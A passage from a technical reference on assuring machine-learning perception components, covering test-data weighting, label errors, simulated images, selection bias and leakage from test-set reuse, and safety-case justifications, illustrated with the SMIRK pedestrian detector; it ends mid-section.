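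Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the mix of test data affects measured accuracy, using a program that tells cats from dogs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use there would be 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, and both could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results to match that ratio.

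The same calculation works for a road-sign detector. In this invented example, the team tests the detector on 1,000 stop signs from each of four conditions, then weights each miss rate by the share of the car's stop-sign encounters that occur in that condition.

| Condition | Missed of 1,000 | Miss rate | Share of signs on the road | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 5 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
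| Light rain by day | 10 | 1.0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Dry night | 30 | 3.0% | 13% | 0.39% |
| Heavy rain | 120 | 12.0% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Overall | 165 of 4,000 | 4.1% unweighted | 100% | 1.13% weighted |

The balanced test gives 4.1%, nearly four times the expected rate on the road. A test set of only fair-weather photographs would give 0.5%, which is too low. The weighted rate is the right one for estimating how many accidents to expect. But a car misses 12% of stop signs for as long as it drives in heavy rain, so the team also has to compare the rate in each condition with the limit.

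Wiesbrock recommends drawing test cases in proportion to how often they occur. That gives the right average without weighting, but only about 80 of 4,000 signs would be in heavy rain, too few to measure the miss rate there well. Testing equal numbers of signs in each condition and then weighting the results gives a much better estimate for heavy rain, but the overall rate then depends heavily on the five misses on clear days, which account for about three-quarters of the sampling variance. If the team mainly needs the overall rate, it should add clear-day signs.

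The safety case needs evidence for the weights, which have to be shares of the signs the car encounters, not of the hours in a year, because people drive less in some weather. The weights also depend on where the car is sold. If heavy rain accounted for 6% of signs instead of 2%, and clear days for 66%, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.13% to 1.59%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires a well-defined and validated operational design domain for such estimates, since the data have to come from it.

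Conditions can also be correlated. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time and dawn or dusk makes up 8% of driving. If they were independent, they would coincide 0.08% of the time, but if a third of all fog occurs at dawn or dusk, the true share is about four times as high. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how often each condition occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. He would divide the conditions until the failure rate is about the same throughout each cell, but concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically in practice. He thinks any approximation is better than none, which is reasonable if the team also repeats the calculation with less favourable weights.

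### Estimating performance by situation

*CUBICS*, the 2026 method of Herd and colleagues, combines separate results for each condition with beliefs about how often the conditions occur. It has four steps:

1. Divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night.
2. Count the successes and failures in each situation and express them as a subjective-logic opinion.
3. Form another opinion about how often each situation occurs.
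4. Combine the two into an overall estimate that carries the uncertainty of both.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on invented data, setting a failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates converged on those rates. Each situation in the simulation had a fixed failure rate, and there was no doubt about which situation applied, so the result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

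On the real driving images, the YOLOv12 detector's recall, the share of people it found, was 65% on clear days and 58% on rainy nights (218 of 375). Weighting the results by situation left the overall recall unchanged at 65.3%. This was bound to happen if the weights came from the test images, because multiplying each situation's recall by its share of the test set and adding the results gives the original average. Correcting an unrepresentative test set requires outside information about the conditions of use. For example, if a car met half its pedestrians on clear days and half on rainy nights, the expected recall would be 61.6%.

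The weighting made the uncertainty about 21 times as large as in the pooled estimate. By the method's formula, the evidence was equivalent to about 1,150 cases instead of 24,650. The uncertainty grew because there was little evidence from rare situations and it was unclear how common each one is.

The estimates also depend on knowing which situation each image belongs to. Herd and colleagues tested this by deliberately mislabelling some clear-day results as snowy nights or foggy dawns, and found that small errors visibly affected the fog estimate. CUBICS puts the recall for the 22 people in fog at 25%. A rough calculation from the paper's figures gives 51% if just 1% of the clear-day cases, with the usual clear-day recall, are added to that group. Herd and colleagues report that such mislabelling increases uncertainty, but under their own formula the uncertainty of the fog estimate would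 fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Because wrong weather labels would make the fog result look both better and more certain, a team should check the condition labels of its rarest situations by hand.

Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that no situation covers conditions nobody thought of.

### How wrong labels change the measured rate

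Testers count a failure when the model disagrees with the label, so they need the label to be right. Krause and colleagues measured how much label quality matters in a study of retinal images, which the AMLAS guidance cites. They first took the majority vote of three specialists as the correct diagnosis, then had the same specialists settle their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors when judged against the second set of labels.

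Random labelling mistakes usually make a good model look worse. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is wrong on 1% of images, and 3% of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The model and label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 3.9% of images. If the requirement allows errors on at most 2% of images, the team would reject a model that meets it.

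Labelling mistakes are more dangerous when the model makes the same mistakes, because the test doesn't count them as errors. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 stop signs, and the labellers overlook 50 of them, mostly behind branches. The model finds 10 of those 50 and misses 40, and it also misses 20 of the 950 labelled signs. The measured miss rate is 20 ÷ 950 = 2.1%, while the true rate is 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%. The 10 signs that only the model found are counted as false positives.

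Checking only the labels that differ from the model's output would make this worse. Reviewers would look at the 10 false positives, see real signs and correct the labels, which would improve the score. They would have no reason to look for the 40 signs that both the labellers and the model missed. To find these, people who have seen neither the labels nor the model's output need to search a random sample of images. Later frames from the same video help, because the car is closer and the branches no longer hide the sign.

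Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, built a framework called pyAC that turns checks of this kind into evidence for a safety case. It runs in Jupyter Notebook, where a single document holds explanations, runnable code and results. Data scientists already work with such notebooks and seldom know the specialist tools for safety arguments. The framework has three main elements, which the researchers demonstrate on traffic-sign images:

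- A claim, for example that the team has dealt with data in which the label doesn't match the image.
- A measure that supports the claim, such as finding wrong labels and correcting them.
- A blueprint, which is a notebook that carries out the measure step by step. The one for labels uses confident learning, a technique that compares labels with a model's predicted probabilities to pick out suspicious ones. People then check these and correct them if necessary.

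The completed notebook includes the versions of the data and model, a justification of the method and a conclusion. The team can export it to the tool that holds the rest of the safety case, and an outside assessor can rerun the code. This is a practical advantage over a report that gives only the final figure.

Jöckel and colleagues ask for test data that the model's developers have not used, with representative inputs and correct labels. They divide the work on data into phases, one of which, data analysis, is for finding and fixing weak points. The claim for this phase is only that the checks are as effective as is reasonably practicable, so a completed label notebook doesn't show how many wrong labels are left. A later phase, data testing, estimates that number. The paper illustrates the tool but doesn't measure whether it improves safety cases. Confident learning looks for labels to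 which a model assigns a low probability, so it can overlook errors that the model also makes.

### When simulated images count as evidence

Teams use simulated images when real ones are too rare, dangerous or expensive to collect. SMIRK's test images are all simulated, which is adequate for a claim about a simulated car. For a real car, the team has to show that the differences between simulation and reality do not significantly affect the model's performance.

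Synthetic rain might darken an image and add streaks but leave out drops on the lens, reflections from a wet road, and the way distant signs fade into the background. Engineers should list such differences and say which could affect detection. They should also record the simulator's settings so that others can regenerate the images. The AMLAS guidance raises the possibility that a simulator needs its own approval, much as some software tools do under aviation standards.

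Comparing real and synthetic conditions directly gives stronger evidence. Suppose a team photographs 100 signs from the same positions on a dry day and in heavy rain, then adds synthetic rain to the dry images. The detector misses 14 signs in the real rain and 7 in the synthetic rain. It misses six signs in both, eight only in the real rain and one only in the synthetic rain. If both kinds of rain were equally difficult, the real rain would account for eight or more of those last nine misses only about 2% of the time. The synthetic rain is probably too easy, and the team should not use it to show that the detector meets its limit.

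Similar miss rates on synthetic and real images can be misleading if there are few real images. If the detector misses 3% of signs in 2,000 synthetic images and 3 of 60 signs in real rain, the 95% upper bound on the real miss rate is 12.4%, about four times the synthetic rate. The team can still use the synthetic images to look for weaknesses, since a model that fails in synthetic rain that is easier than real rain will probably fail in real rain too.

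The team should report internal test results separately for real and synthetic images. If it also added synthetic rain to the development data, it should produce the synthetic test images with a different method, because the model may have learned to handle only the rain streaks that one program produces.

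## Does choosing the model with the test data spoil the result?

Even test data that match the conditions of use and have correct labels can give too high a score if the team uses them to decide which model to release. In AMLAS, developers test candidate models on the internal test data, revise those that fall short, test again and then pick one. They therefore choose the model partly because of the score that appears in the safety case.

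Using the test data to choose and revise models creates two biases. Selection bias comes from choosing the model with the highest score, because that model has usually been lucky with these test cases. Adaptation bias comes from changing a model in response to its results, because the changes may suit these test cases better than new ones. A team can correct for selection bias with a short calculation, but adaptation bias is harder to correct for, since each new model depends on what the developers learned from earlier results.

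### Picking the best of 20 candidates

Suppose a detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians. A team trains 20 candidates, each with a true recall of 92%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pedestrians. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true recall, or about 93.6%. A single candidate has about a 13% chance of scoring at least 93%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 94%.

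The calculation assumes that the candidates make independent errors, which is unlikely. They learned from the same images and tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark clothes or half out of the picture. In the extreme case, all 20 candidates miss the same 80 pedestrians and score 92%, so choosing among them does not inflate the score.

A team can estimate this bias by counting the pedestrians on which two candidates disagree, with one finding the person and the other not. If the average count over all pairs of candidates is *d* and there are *n* pedestrians, the best of 20 scores is too high by about 1.87 × √(*d* ÷ 2) ÷ *n*. Independent candidates would disagree on about 147 of the 1,000 pedestrians, which gives the 1.6 points above. If they disagree on only 40, the bias falls to 0.8 points and the best score averages 92.8%, just below the limit. Related test cases increase the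 bias. If the 1,000 pedestrians carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the bias for independent candidates doubles to 3.2 points.

The Bonferroni correction for testing many slices also works for testing many candidate models. A team that tests *k* candidates allows each a risk of 5% ÷ *k*. The total risk then stays at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The correction therefore holds however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary when the correlation is high.

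With 1,000 pedestrians and a 93% recall limit, a single model can miss at most 56 people and still pass under the usual 95% confidence bound. If the bound is corrected for choosing among 20 candidates, a model can miss at most 47. Without the correction, if all 20 had a recall just below 93% and made independent errors, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would pass. If their recall were 92%, the chance would be about 4%. An uncorrected confidence bound therefore gives some protection against clearly weak models, but little against borderline ones.

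The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. To show a failure rate of at most 1% if it sees no failures, a team needs 299 independent cases for one candidate, 528 for 10, 597 for 20 and 986 for 1,000. The number of candidates must include every one the team ran on the test data, even those it discarded. If the team scores a model on the test data after each of ten passes through the training data and keeps the best version, it has tested ten candidates.

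### Revising models after seeing their results

Adapting a model to earlier test scores can inflate its score much faster than picking the best of several models. Suppose a developer submits 101 programs that guess yes or no at random for 1,000 test images. Each scores about 50%, and the luckiest about 54%. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and lets all 101 vote on each image. The vote scores about 60% on these images but 50% on new ones. It beats the luckiest program on the test images because it uses a little information from every score, not just the highest.

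*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) studies this situation, in which an analyst repeatedly uses the same held-out data and bases each question on earlier answers. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that, in the worst case, the number of test cases needed to answer *k* such questions accurately grows with the square root of *k*. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, it grows only with the logarithm of *k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 questions multiplies the square root by ten but only doubles the logarithm.

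Reusing test data distorts the result less when developers learn less from each test. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a rule for running a public ranking of models, releases a new score only when a model clearly beats the best one so far. The test set then needs to be only about as large as it would if the models were independent of it. Researchers who react only to convincing improvements follow roughly the same rule without intending to.

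Allouah and Duchi asked whether this protection survives when models have several scores and can be the best in many ways. They proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases needed still grows with the logarithm of *k*. Once the number of criteria exceeds a certain multiple of that logarithm, it grows with the square root of *k* again. They also attacked four collections of tests for language models, using the voting trick with between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. In one version, the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the separate scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria.

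The 90th-percentile gap between the reused and the fresh test questions, averaged over the four collections, was 4.1 percentage points with overall records and 8.4 with separate scores. A tenth of the attacks produced a larger gap. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with separate scores.

No development team submits thousands of random models, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary work. But a safety case has many criteria: SMIRK's developers had six performance requirements and results for seven slices. AMLAS guidance is to look for Pareto-optimal candidates, which corresponds to the richer kind of feedback in this experiment. Reassuring experience with single-score public rankings may therefore not apply to such a team.

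### What reuse has cost in practice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) is the best-known test of whether reusing test data spoils results. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set brought more than one point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more accuracy, because researchers had had more chances to adapt them to the old test set. They lost less, so the main cause was probably a slight difference between the old and new images.

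That helps someone who wants to know which model is better, but in a safety case the model has to meet a fixed limit. If the limit is 93% and the model scores 95%, even the smallest of these drops would take it below the limit, whatever the cause.

A study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate model, also found little sign of severe overfitting to reused test data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) collects explanations for such results. One is that reuse causes less bias when a model chooses among many classes, so this explanation helps least for a component that answers yes or no. Another comes from Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test data. If a short description is enough,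 the developers can't have learned much from the test data either. Models trained on the same data also tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand of them may differ as little as a few dozen independent ones would.

For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (which determines how far each training step changes the model). They picked one version by its score on a validation set and one by its score on the test set, then compared the two versions' test scores.

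- Both methods picked an equally good version in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on a simplified digit-recognition task, nearly always because they picked the same one. In a language task about recognising paraphrases, this happened in only 13% of runs.
- For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in the main results, the average gain from picking on the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image tasks it was about half that variation.
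- The gain was still statistically significant on every task. On two of them, about three versions were enough to produce it.
- The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on test data is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. The first conclusion doesn't carry over to a safety case, because a limit of 93% doesn't rise with the scores. Selection only raises scores, unlike variation between runs, which can also lower them. The experiment also measured only the effect of selection, because a random process chose all the settings and nobody revised a model after looking at its mistakes. Developers who follow AMLAS both select models and revise them in this way.

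### How test data leak into development

In a footnote, Hawkins and colleagues define data leakage as letting the development process see the internal test data. Their own procedure involves leakage by that definition, because in their example of a model that fails in bright sunlight, the developers study the test images it got wrong and then collect more like them for development. A team can hardly improve a model without doing this, so a safety case should state how much of the test data the developers saw instead of claiming that they saw none.

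Other leaks are accidental, and several are easy to overlook.

- Near copies. A medical team may rotate each X-ray in steps of one degree, up to 15 degrees either way, to make 31 versions of it. If the team then assigns the images to the sets at random, practically every test image has a near copy in the training data. Successive video frames cause the same problem. SMIRK's developers avoided it by keeping each sequence together and giving each set its own simulated people.
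- Shared sources. The same patient, street or camera can appear in two sets even though no image does.
- Preparing all the data at once. Suppose a team fills in missing blood pressures from the patients' ages. If it works out the relationship between age and blood pressure from all patients, including those in the test set, the training data contain information about the test patients.
- Stopping or tuning on the test data. The makers of the ImageNet collection withhold its official test labels, so researchers usually report results on its validation set. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the standard example code for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, checks the model on this set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.
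- Inherited models. A team that starts from somebody else's detector may not know which images that detector learned from. This is a real risk when the test data come from a public collection.

Unlike selection bias, the bias from leakage doesn't shrink with more test cases. Suppose that 40% of the test images have near copies in the training data. The model finds 99% of the pedestrians in those and 90% in the rest, so its recall is 93.6% on the test data and 90% on new images. A million test images in the same proportions would give the same recall with a much narrower confidence interval. A team can check for leakage by finding the most similar training image for each test image, then comparing the model's scores on test images with and without a close match.

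### Remedies

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to choose the model on other data. If the developers choose it on the validation part of the development data and run only that model on the internal test data, *k* is 1 and the ordinary bound applies. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, the model can then miss up to 56 people and still pass, instead of 47. A model whose true miss rate is 5% would pass about 83% of the time with a limit of 56, but only about 37% of the time with a limit of 47. In AMLAS, the internal test results are meant to guide the choice, so a team following it closely can split the internal test data, compare the candidates on one part and test the chosen model on the other.

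SMIRK's developers took something close to this approach. They set the detector's threshold, the filter's limit and the 10-metre cut-off for the filter on the validation images. The internal test could therefore reveal problems with these settings, and it showed that the detector alone produced four times the permitted rate of false positives. If they had set the threshold on the internal test data, they could have raised it until the spheres and cones disappeared from the results, and the detector would have appeared to meet the requirement without the filter. However, SMIRK's validation images show the same three people as its training images, so they were a poor guide to how the settings would work for anyone else. The developers could have trained on two of the people, tuned on the third and repeated this for each person in turn.

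The development log should record every run on the internal test data, with the date, the model and data versions, which results the developers saw, and what they changed afterwards. A reviewer needs the log to find *k* and to see whether the developers saw only a score or also the images behind it. The log that Borg and colleagues published describes the training and the choice of threshold, but not how often the team ran the internal test.

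The effect of adapting models to test results can be calculated if developers learn only a limited amount from each test. Suppose they make up to ten attempts, hear only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stop at the first pass. They reach the fifth model only after hearing "fail" four times, so the results they have heard by then are always the same. The ten possible models are therefore fixed in advance, as if the team had listed them, and a team with a 1% limit needs 528 cases with no failures. If the developers continue after a pass and let each answer affect the next model, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the team needs 988 cases with no failures. If they examine the failed images, the possibilities can't be counted so simply.

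Dwork and colleagues designed a more elaborate method, Thresholdout, in which a program controls the developers' access to the held-out data. When they request a score, the program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the method can handle only a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the size of the held-out set. Neural networks pose a more immediate problem because they usually score much better on images they learned from, so nearly every request would use up some of the budget. A team could compare the held-out score with the validation score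 instead, but for a dozen candidates, a pass/fail rule is easier to explain to a reviewer.

The most complete solution is to test on fresh data. Once developers have studied the failures in a test set, they can move those images to the development data and collect new ones for the next test. If new data are expensive, the team can split the test set in two, letting developers examine the failures in one part but see only the overall result for the other.

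### Choosing among models that all pass

Several candidate models often meet every requirement, and the Pareto-optimal ones differ in which errors they make. As an invented example, suppose three stop-sign detectors all meet limits of 5% missed frames and 1% false detections. The car examines ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 360 of those contain a stop sign.

| Candidate | Missed frames | False detections | Missed per hour | False per hour |
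|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 0.2% | 16.2 | 71 |
| B | 3.0% | 0.5% | 10.8 | 178 |
| C | 2.0% | 0.9% | 7.2 | 321 |

A fourth detector with 3.5% missed frames and 0.6% false detections would not be worth considering, because B is better on both measures. Moving from A to B avoids 5.4 missed frames an hour and adds 107 false detections, so B is the better choice only if a missed frame does at least 20 times as much harm as a false detection. Moving from B to C is worthwhile if a missed frame does at least 40 times as much harm. These thresholds can't be worked out from the percentages alone, because a false detection can occur in a hundred times as many frames as a miss can.

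The ratio of harms should come from the hazard analysis, and the team should write it down before seeing the scores. With an emergency brake like SMIRK, a driver can usually make up for a missed pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. This favours a model with few false positives. The table also treats all frames alike, though the car may combine several frames before it acts. A better version would count missed signs and unnecessary stops.

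The team also has to consider how close each candidate is to its limits. C's false detection rate of 0.9% is so close to the 1% limit that the team would need about 27,000 independent frames for an even chance of showing that C meets it. A or B would need far fewer.

A team can rank candidate models on one combined measure instead of choosing among Pareto-optimal models, but it then makes the trade-off when it chooses the measure. The YOLOv5 software ranks models by a formula that gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and 90% to average precision averaged over ten levels of strictness about how tightly the boxes fit. Borg and colleagues used only average precision at 0.5, because a single measure is easier to interpret. This measure suits a system for which detecting a person matters more than locating them exactly. They report that choosing the formula involves fundamental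 decisions that the whole project team must agree on.

### What independent verification adds

Verification data address both biases, because nobody has used them to choose or revise a model. Independent testers run one model on them once, so the bound for a single model applies without correction. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to match how critical the model is. The data might come from different hospitals, and the testers might belong to another team or organisation. The testers keep a log of how they prevented the developers from seeing the data.

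Testers should also look for failures that the developers did not expect. Paterson and colleagues would test their stop-sign detector at the extremes of each condition and on combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They would then increase the fog step by step until the detector no longer met its limit. Unlike a single score, this shows how much margin the model has.

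A verification set gives this protection only once. If the model fails and the developers study the failures, the set becomes a second internal test set, and the revised model needs new verification data.

SMIRK's verification data contain 208,884 images of three new people (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) and two new shapes, cubes and pyramids. The table compares them with the internal test data.

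| | Internal, detector alone | Internal, with filter | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians, all distances | 191 | 212 | 4,255 | 7,017 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| True positives per image within 80 m (at least 93%) | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False negatives per image within 50 m (at most 7%) | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
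| False positives per image within 80 m (at most 0.1%) | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Recall for occluded pedestrians | 78% | 76% | 84% | 78% |

The rise in the detector's misses from 191 to 4,255 is not a sign that the developers had overfitted to the internal test data. About 95% of the 4,255 misses (4,035) are images of the child more than 80 metres away, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians, compared with 0.17% in the internal test.

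Borg and colleagues treat anything beyond 80 metres as outside the operational design domain. This is not quite consistent with the rest of the safety case, which requires SMIRK to react whenever a collision is less than four seconds away. If the car is doing 70 km/h and a child runs towards it at 15 km/h, they close at 23.6 metres per second, so a collision is four seconds away when they are 94 metres apart. The exclusion is probably still reasonable, because the child comes within 80 metres after about 0.6 seconds, which leaves 3.4 seconds to brake, and the combined system found 99.4% of the child images within that distance. The safety case should justify the exclusion with that calculation, because the published description of the domain covers roads, speeds, objects and weather but sets no maximum distance.

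The filter is more concerning. It again did its main job of rejecting every cube and pyramid, although it had seen neither shape in training. But it also often rejected the construction worker. The average miss rate within 50 metres is only 3.2% because the rate is lower for the other two people. For the worker alone, the rate within that distance is about 9% (about 2,600 misses in roughly 29,000 images), which is above the 7% limit. The requirement about appearance covers him, and a man in work clothes on a rural road is an ordinary case.

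SMIRK braked for the worker in all eight system tests that included him (four scenarios and a copy of each with random changes of up to 10%). This is weak evidence, because a filter that rejected him at random in 9% of encounters would still accept him in all eight tests 47% of the time.

Borg and colleagues conclude from the independent tests that SMIRK meets all its requirements. It does meet the criteria in their results tables, but the version with the filter fails the original 99% wording of the five-image requirement. That version had two or more misses in 3,499 of the 152,090 verification sequences, and the original wording allows only 1,521. Without the filter, the detector easily passes this test but produces twice the permitted rate of false positives. On the verification data, therefore, neither version meets all the performance requirements as written, although the version with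 the filter met them on the internal test data.

The developers could extend the filter's training to cover work clothes, but they would then struggle to verify the result. The three data sets already include all eight people in the simulator's catalogue. Every person also walks the same 616 paths in each set, so the verification data could not reveal a weakness that depends on how a pedestrian moves. A new verification set would need new people and paths.

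## What should the sufficiency justification contain, and how is it challenged?

In the internal test, SMIRK's detector and filter together missed 193 of 58,050 pedestrians within 50 metres. The safety case must argue from this count to the claim that the model meets its requirement to miss no more than 7% of such pedestrians. In the AMLAS pattern, the reasons for this step belong in justification J4.1. Hawkins and colleagues leave its contents open, so a team could write "the model was within every limit", which only repeats the result.

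Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate two claims that a team makes whenever it cites evidence. The measured claim describes the evidence itself, such as 193 misses among 58,050 pedestrians. The useful claim describes what the evidence means for the system. To judge how well the first supports the second, they suggest a measure such as

log [P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)],

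where *E* is the measured claim and *C* the useful one. The ratio is large when the result would be likely if the useful claim were true and unlikely if it were false. SMIRK's test for ghost braking, with no false detections in at most 32 crossings, does badly on this measure. Such a result would occur 97% of the time if the true rate were 0.1% of crossings, and 72% of the time if it were 1%. The ratio is about 1.3, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes a good system from one that is ten times worse.

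### Six claims behind the result

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, listed ways in which software tests can fail to support a claim. The test cases may not capture the requirement or may leave gaps. The testers may have the wrong idea of the correct answer, depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and the results may become corrupted before anyone analyses them. Machine learning adds leakage and selection to this list. Together they suggest six claims for J4.1, any of which can be false while the other five are true:

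1. The acceptance criteria match the requirements. Otherwise the team may run a faultless test of the wrong thing.
2. The statistical confidence is adequate. The upper bound on the failure rate has to be within the limit after the team allows for related test cases.
3. The test data fit the conditions of use, and their labels are right.
4. The test data stayed held out. The team gives the number of candidates it ran on them and what the developers saw of the results.
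5. No critical slice fails. A slice is critical if the hazard analysis connects it to serious harm, however few images it contains.
6. The results belong to the model put forward for release.

A reviewer should settle the third and fourth claims before looking at the second, because the second depends on them. If the test data leaked into development, for example, a 95% confidence bound is not a valid bound on the model's performance on new data.

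The last claim needs evidence because models often change between the test and the release. Engineers may convert the model's parameters to less precise numbers so that it runs faster on the car's computer, or update the program that resizes the camera images. To reveal such changes, the test report should list a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, for the model, the filter, the settings and the surrounding code. Anyone can then compare these hashes with those of the released files. If a conversion is unavoidable, the team can run both versions on the same images and count the answers that differ. If none differ in 3,000 independent images, the 95% upper bound on the rate of differing answers is 0.1%.

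### Where to record the reasons

The simplest option is to write the sufficiency justification in J4.1, as a paragraph that refers to the test report. That may be enough for a model whose failures do little harm. But GSN provides no way to attach evidence beneath a justification, so a reviewer who doubts one sentence can't see what supports it.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose putting the reasons to believe the safety argument's claims in a separate confidence argument, so that the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. When engineers mix the two, they tend to include anything that might be relevant to safety, and the argument becomes so long that its weak points are hard to see.

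An assurance claim point, the small black square that AMLAS uses in its Stage 2 pattern, connects the two arguments. It can mark three kinds of link: from a claim to the smaller claims that support it, from a claim to its context, and from a claim to its evidence. For the internal test, it would go on the link between claim G4.2 and the test results, Sn4.1. The confidence argument attached there has two branches:

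- The results are trustworthy. This branch covers the labels, the separation of the test data and the identity of the model.
- The results are appropriate evidence for the claim. This branch covers the criteria, the statistics, the fit with the conditions of use, and the slices.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues insist on both branches because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. Otherwise, a team could show at length that it ran the test correctly without ever explaining why it was the right test.

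In each branch, the team gives its grounds, lists the remaining gaps in its knowledge (assurance deficits) and argues that each is tolerable, either because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the argument hardly depends on the gap. The paper's example is an imaginary insulin pump that a patient might tamper with, and one reason it gives for accepting the gap is that there are no reports of tampering. That reason is weak unless somebody has been collecting reports. Before verification, SMIRK's developers could also have written that they had no reports of the filter rejecting people in work clothes, because nobody had tested it on such people.

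A confidence argument also needs support. The AMLAS learning argument is already a confidence argument, because it attaches to the claim point on the model, so an argument about its test results would be a second level. Burton and Herd mention the term "uncertainty escalator" for a similar regress about probabilities in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues end the regress when no reasonable observer would deny that a document counts as positive evidence. For an internal test, one extra level should usually be enough, because it ends in evidence a reviewer can check directly, such as hashes, counts and the log of test runs.

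The third option is to write down the objections, as Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a revised method for building safety cases and similar arguments. Developers search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence, and record the ones they have answered. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as SMIRK's low recall for occluded pedestrians. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. For example, a hundred nearly identical images do not amount to a hundred test cases.

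The team has to defeat each defeater, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. A team can accept a doubt too easily. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. For the sake of the exercise, the paper assumes that a defeater of the evidence is minor, and the method then allows an assessor to ignore it when weighing the evidence. In a real safety case, that assumption would need support.

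Bloomfield and Rushby also want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. Internal testing can rarely meet that standard on its own. The construction worker in SMIRK's verification data, for example, was credible new information that changed the assessment of the filter. A team can still show that it looked for such information and list the places where it could not look.

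### A model justification for SMIRK

The following justification is an illustration written for this reference, not part of SMIRK's published safety case. It uses only what the developers could have known before verification.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria match the requirements | Each of the first five performance requirements has a formula and a limit | False positives per image is an average over images that nearly all contain a pedestrian | What rate of ghost braking is tolerable |
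| Statistical confidence is adequate | If 110 images count as one case, the upper bounds are 1.2% for missed pedestrians (limit 7%) and 0.84% for sequences with repeated misses (limit 1%) | The objects appear in at most 32 crossings | Whether ghost braking is rare: the upper bound is 8.9% of crossings |
| Data fit the use | The images come from the simulator in which SMIRK drives | Only two people and two shapes; the car stands still | How the filter treats other clothes, and how the system handles a moving view |
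| Data stayed held out | People and shapes differ from the development data; the developers chose the thresholds on other images | The published log does not give the number of internal test runs | How many candidates the team tested |
| No critical slice fails | Recall of at least 99.7% in six slices | Recall of 76% for occluded pedestrians | Whether late detection of these people delays braking |
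| Results belong to the released model | The detector, its threshold, the filter's limit and its 10-metre cut-off are all stated | Someone may retrain the filter and keep the old results | Whether the tested and released files are identical, which hashes would settle |

The text of J4.1 can then be short:

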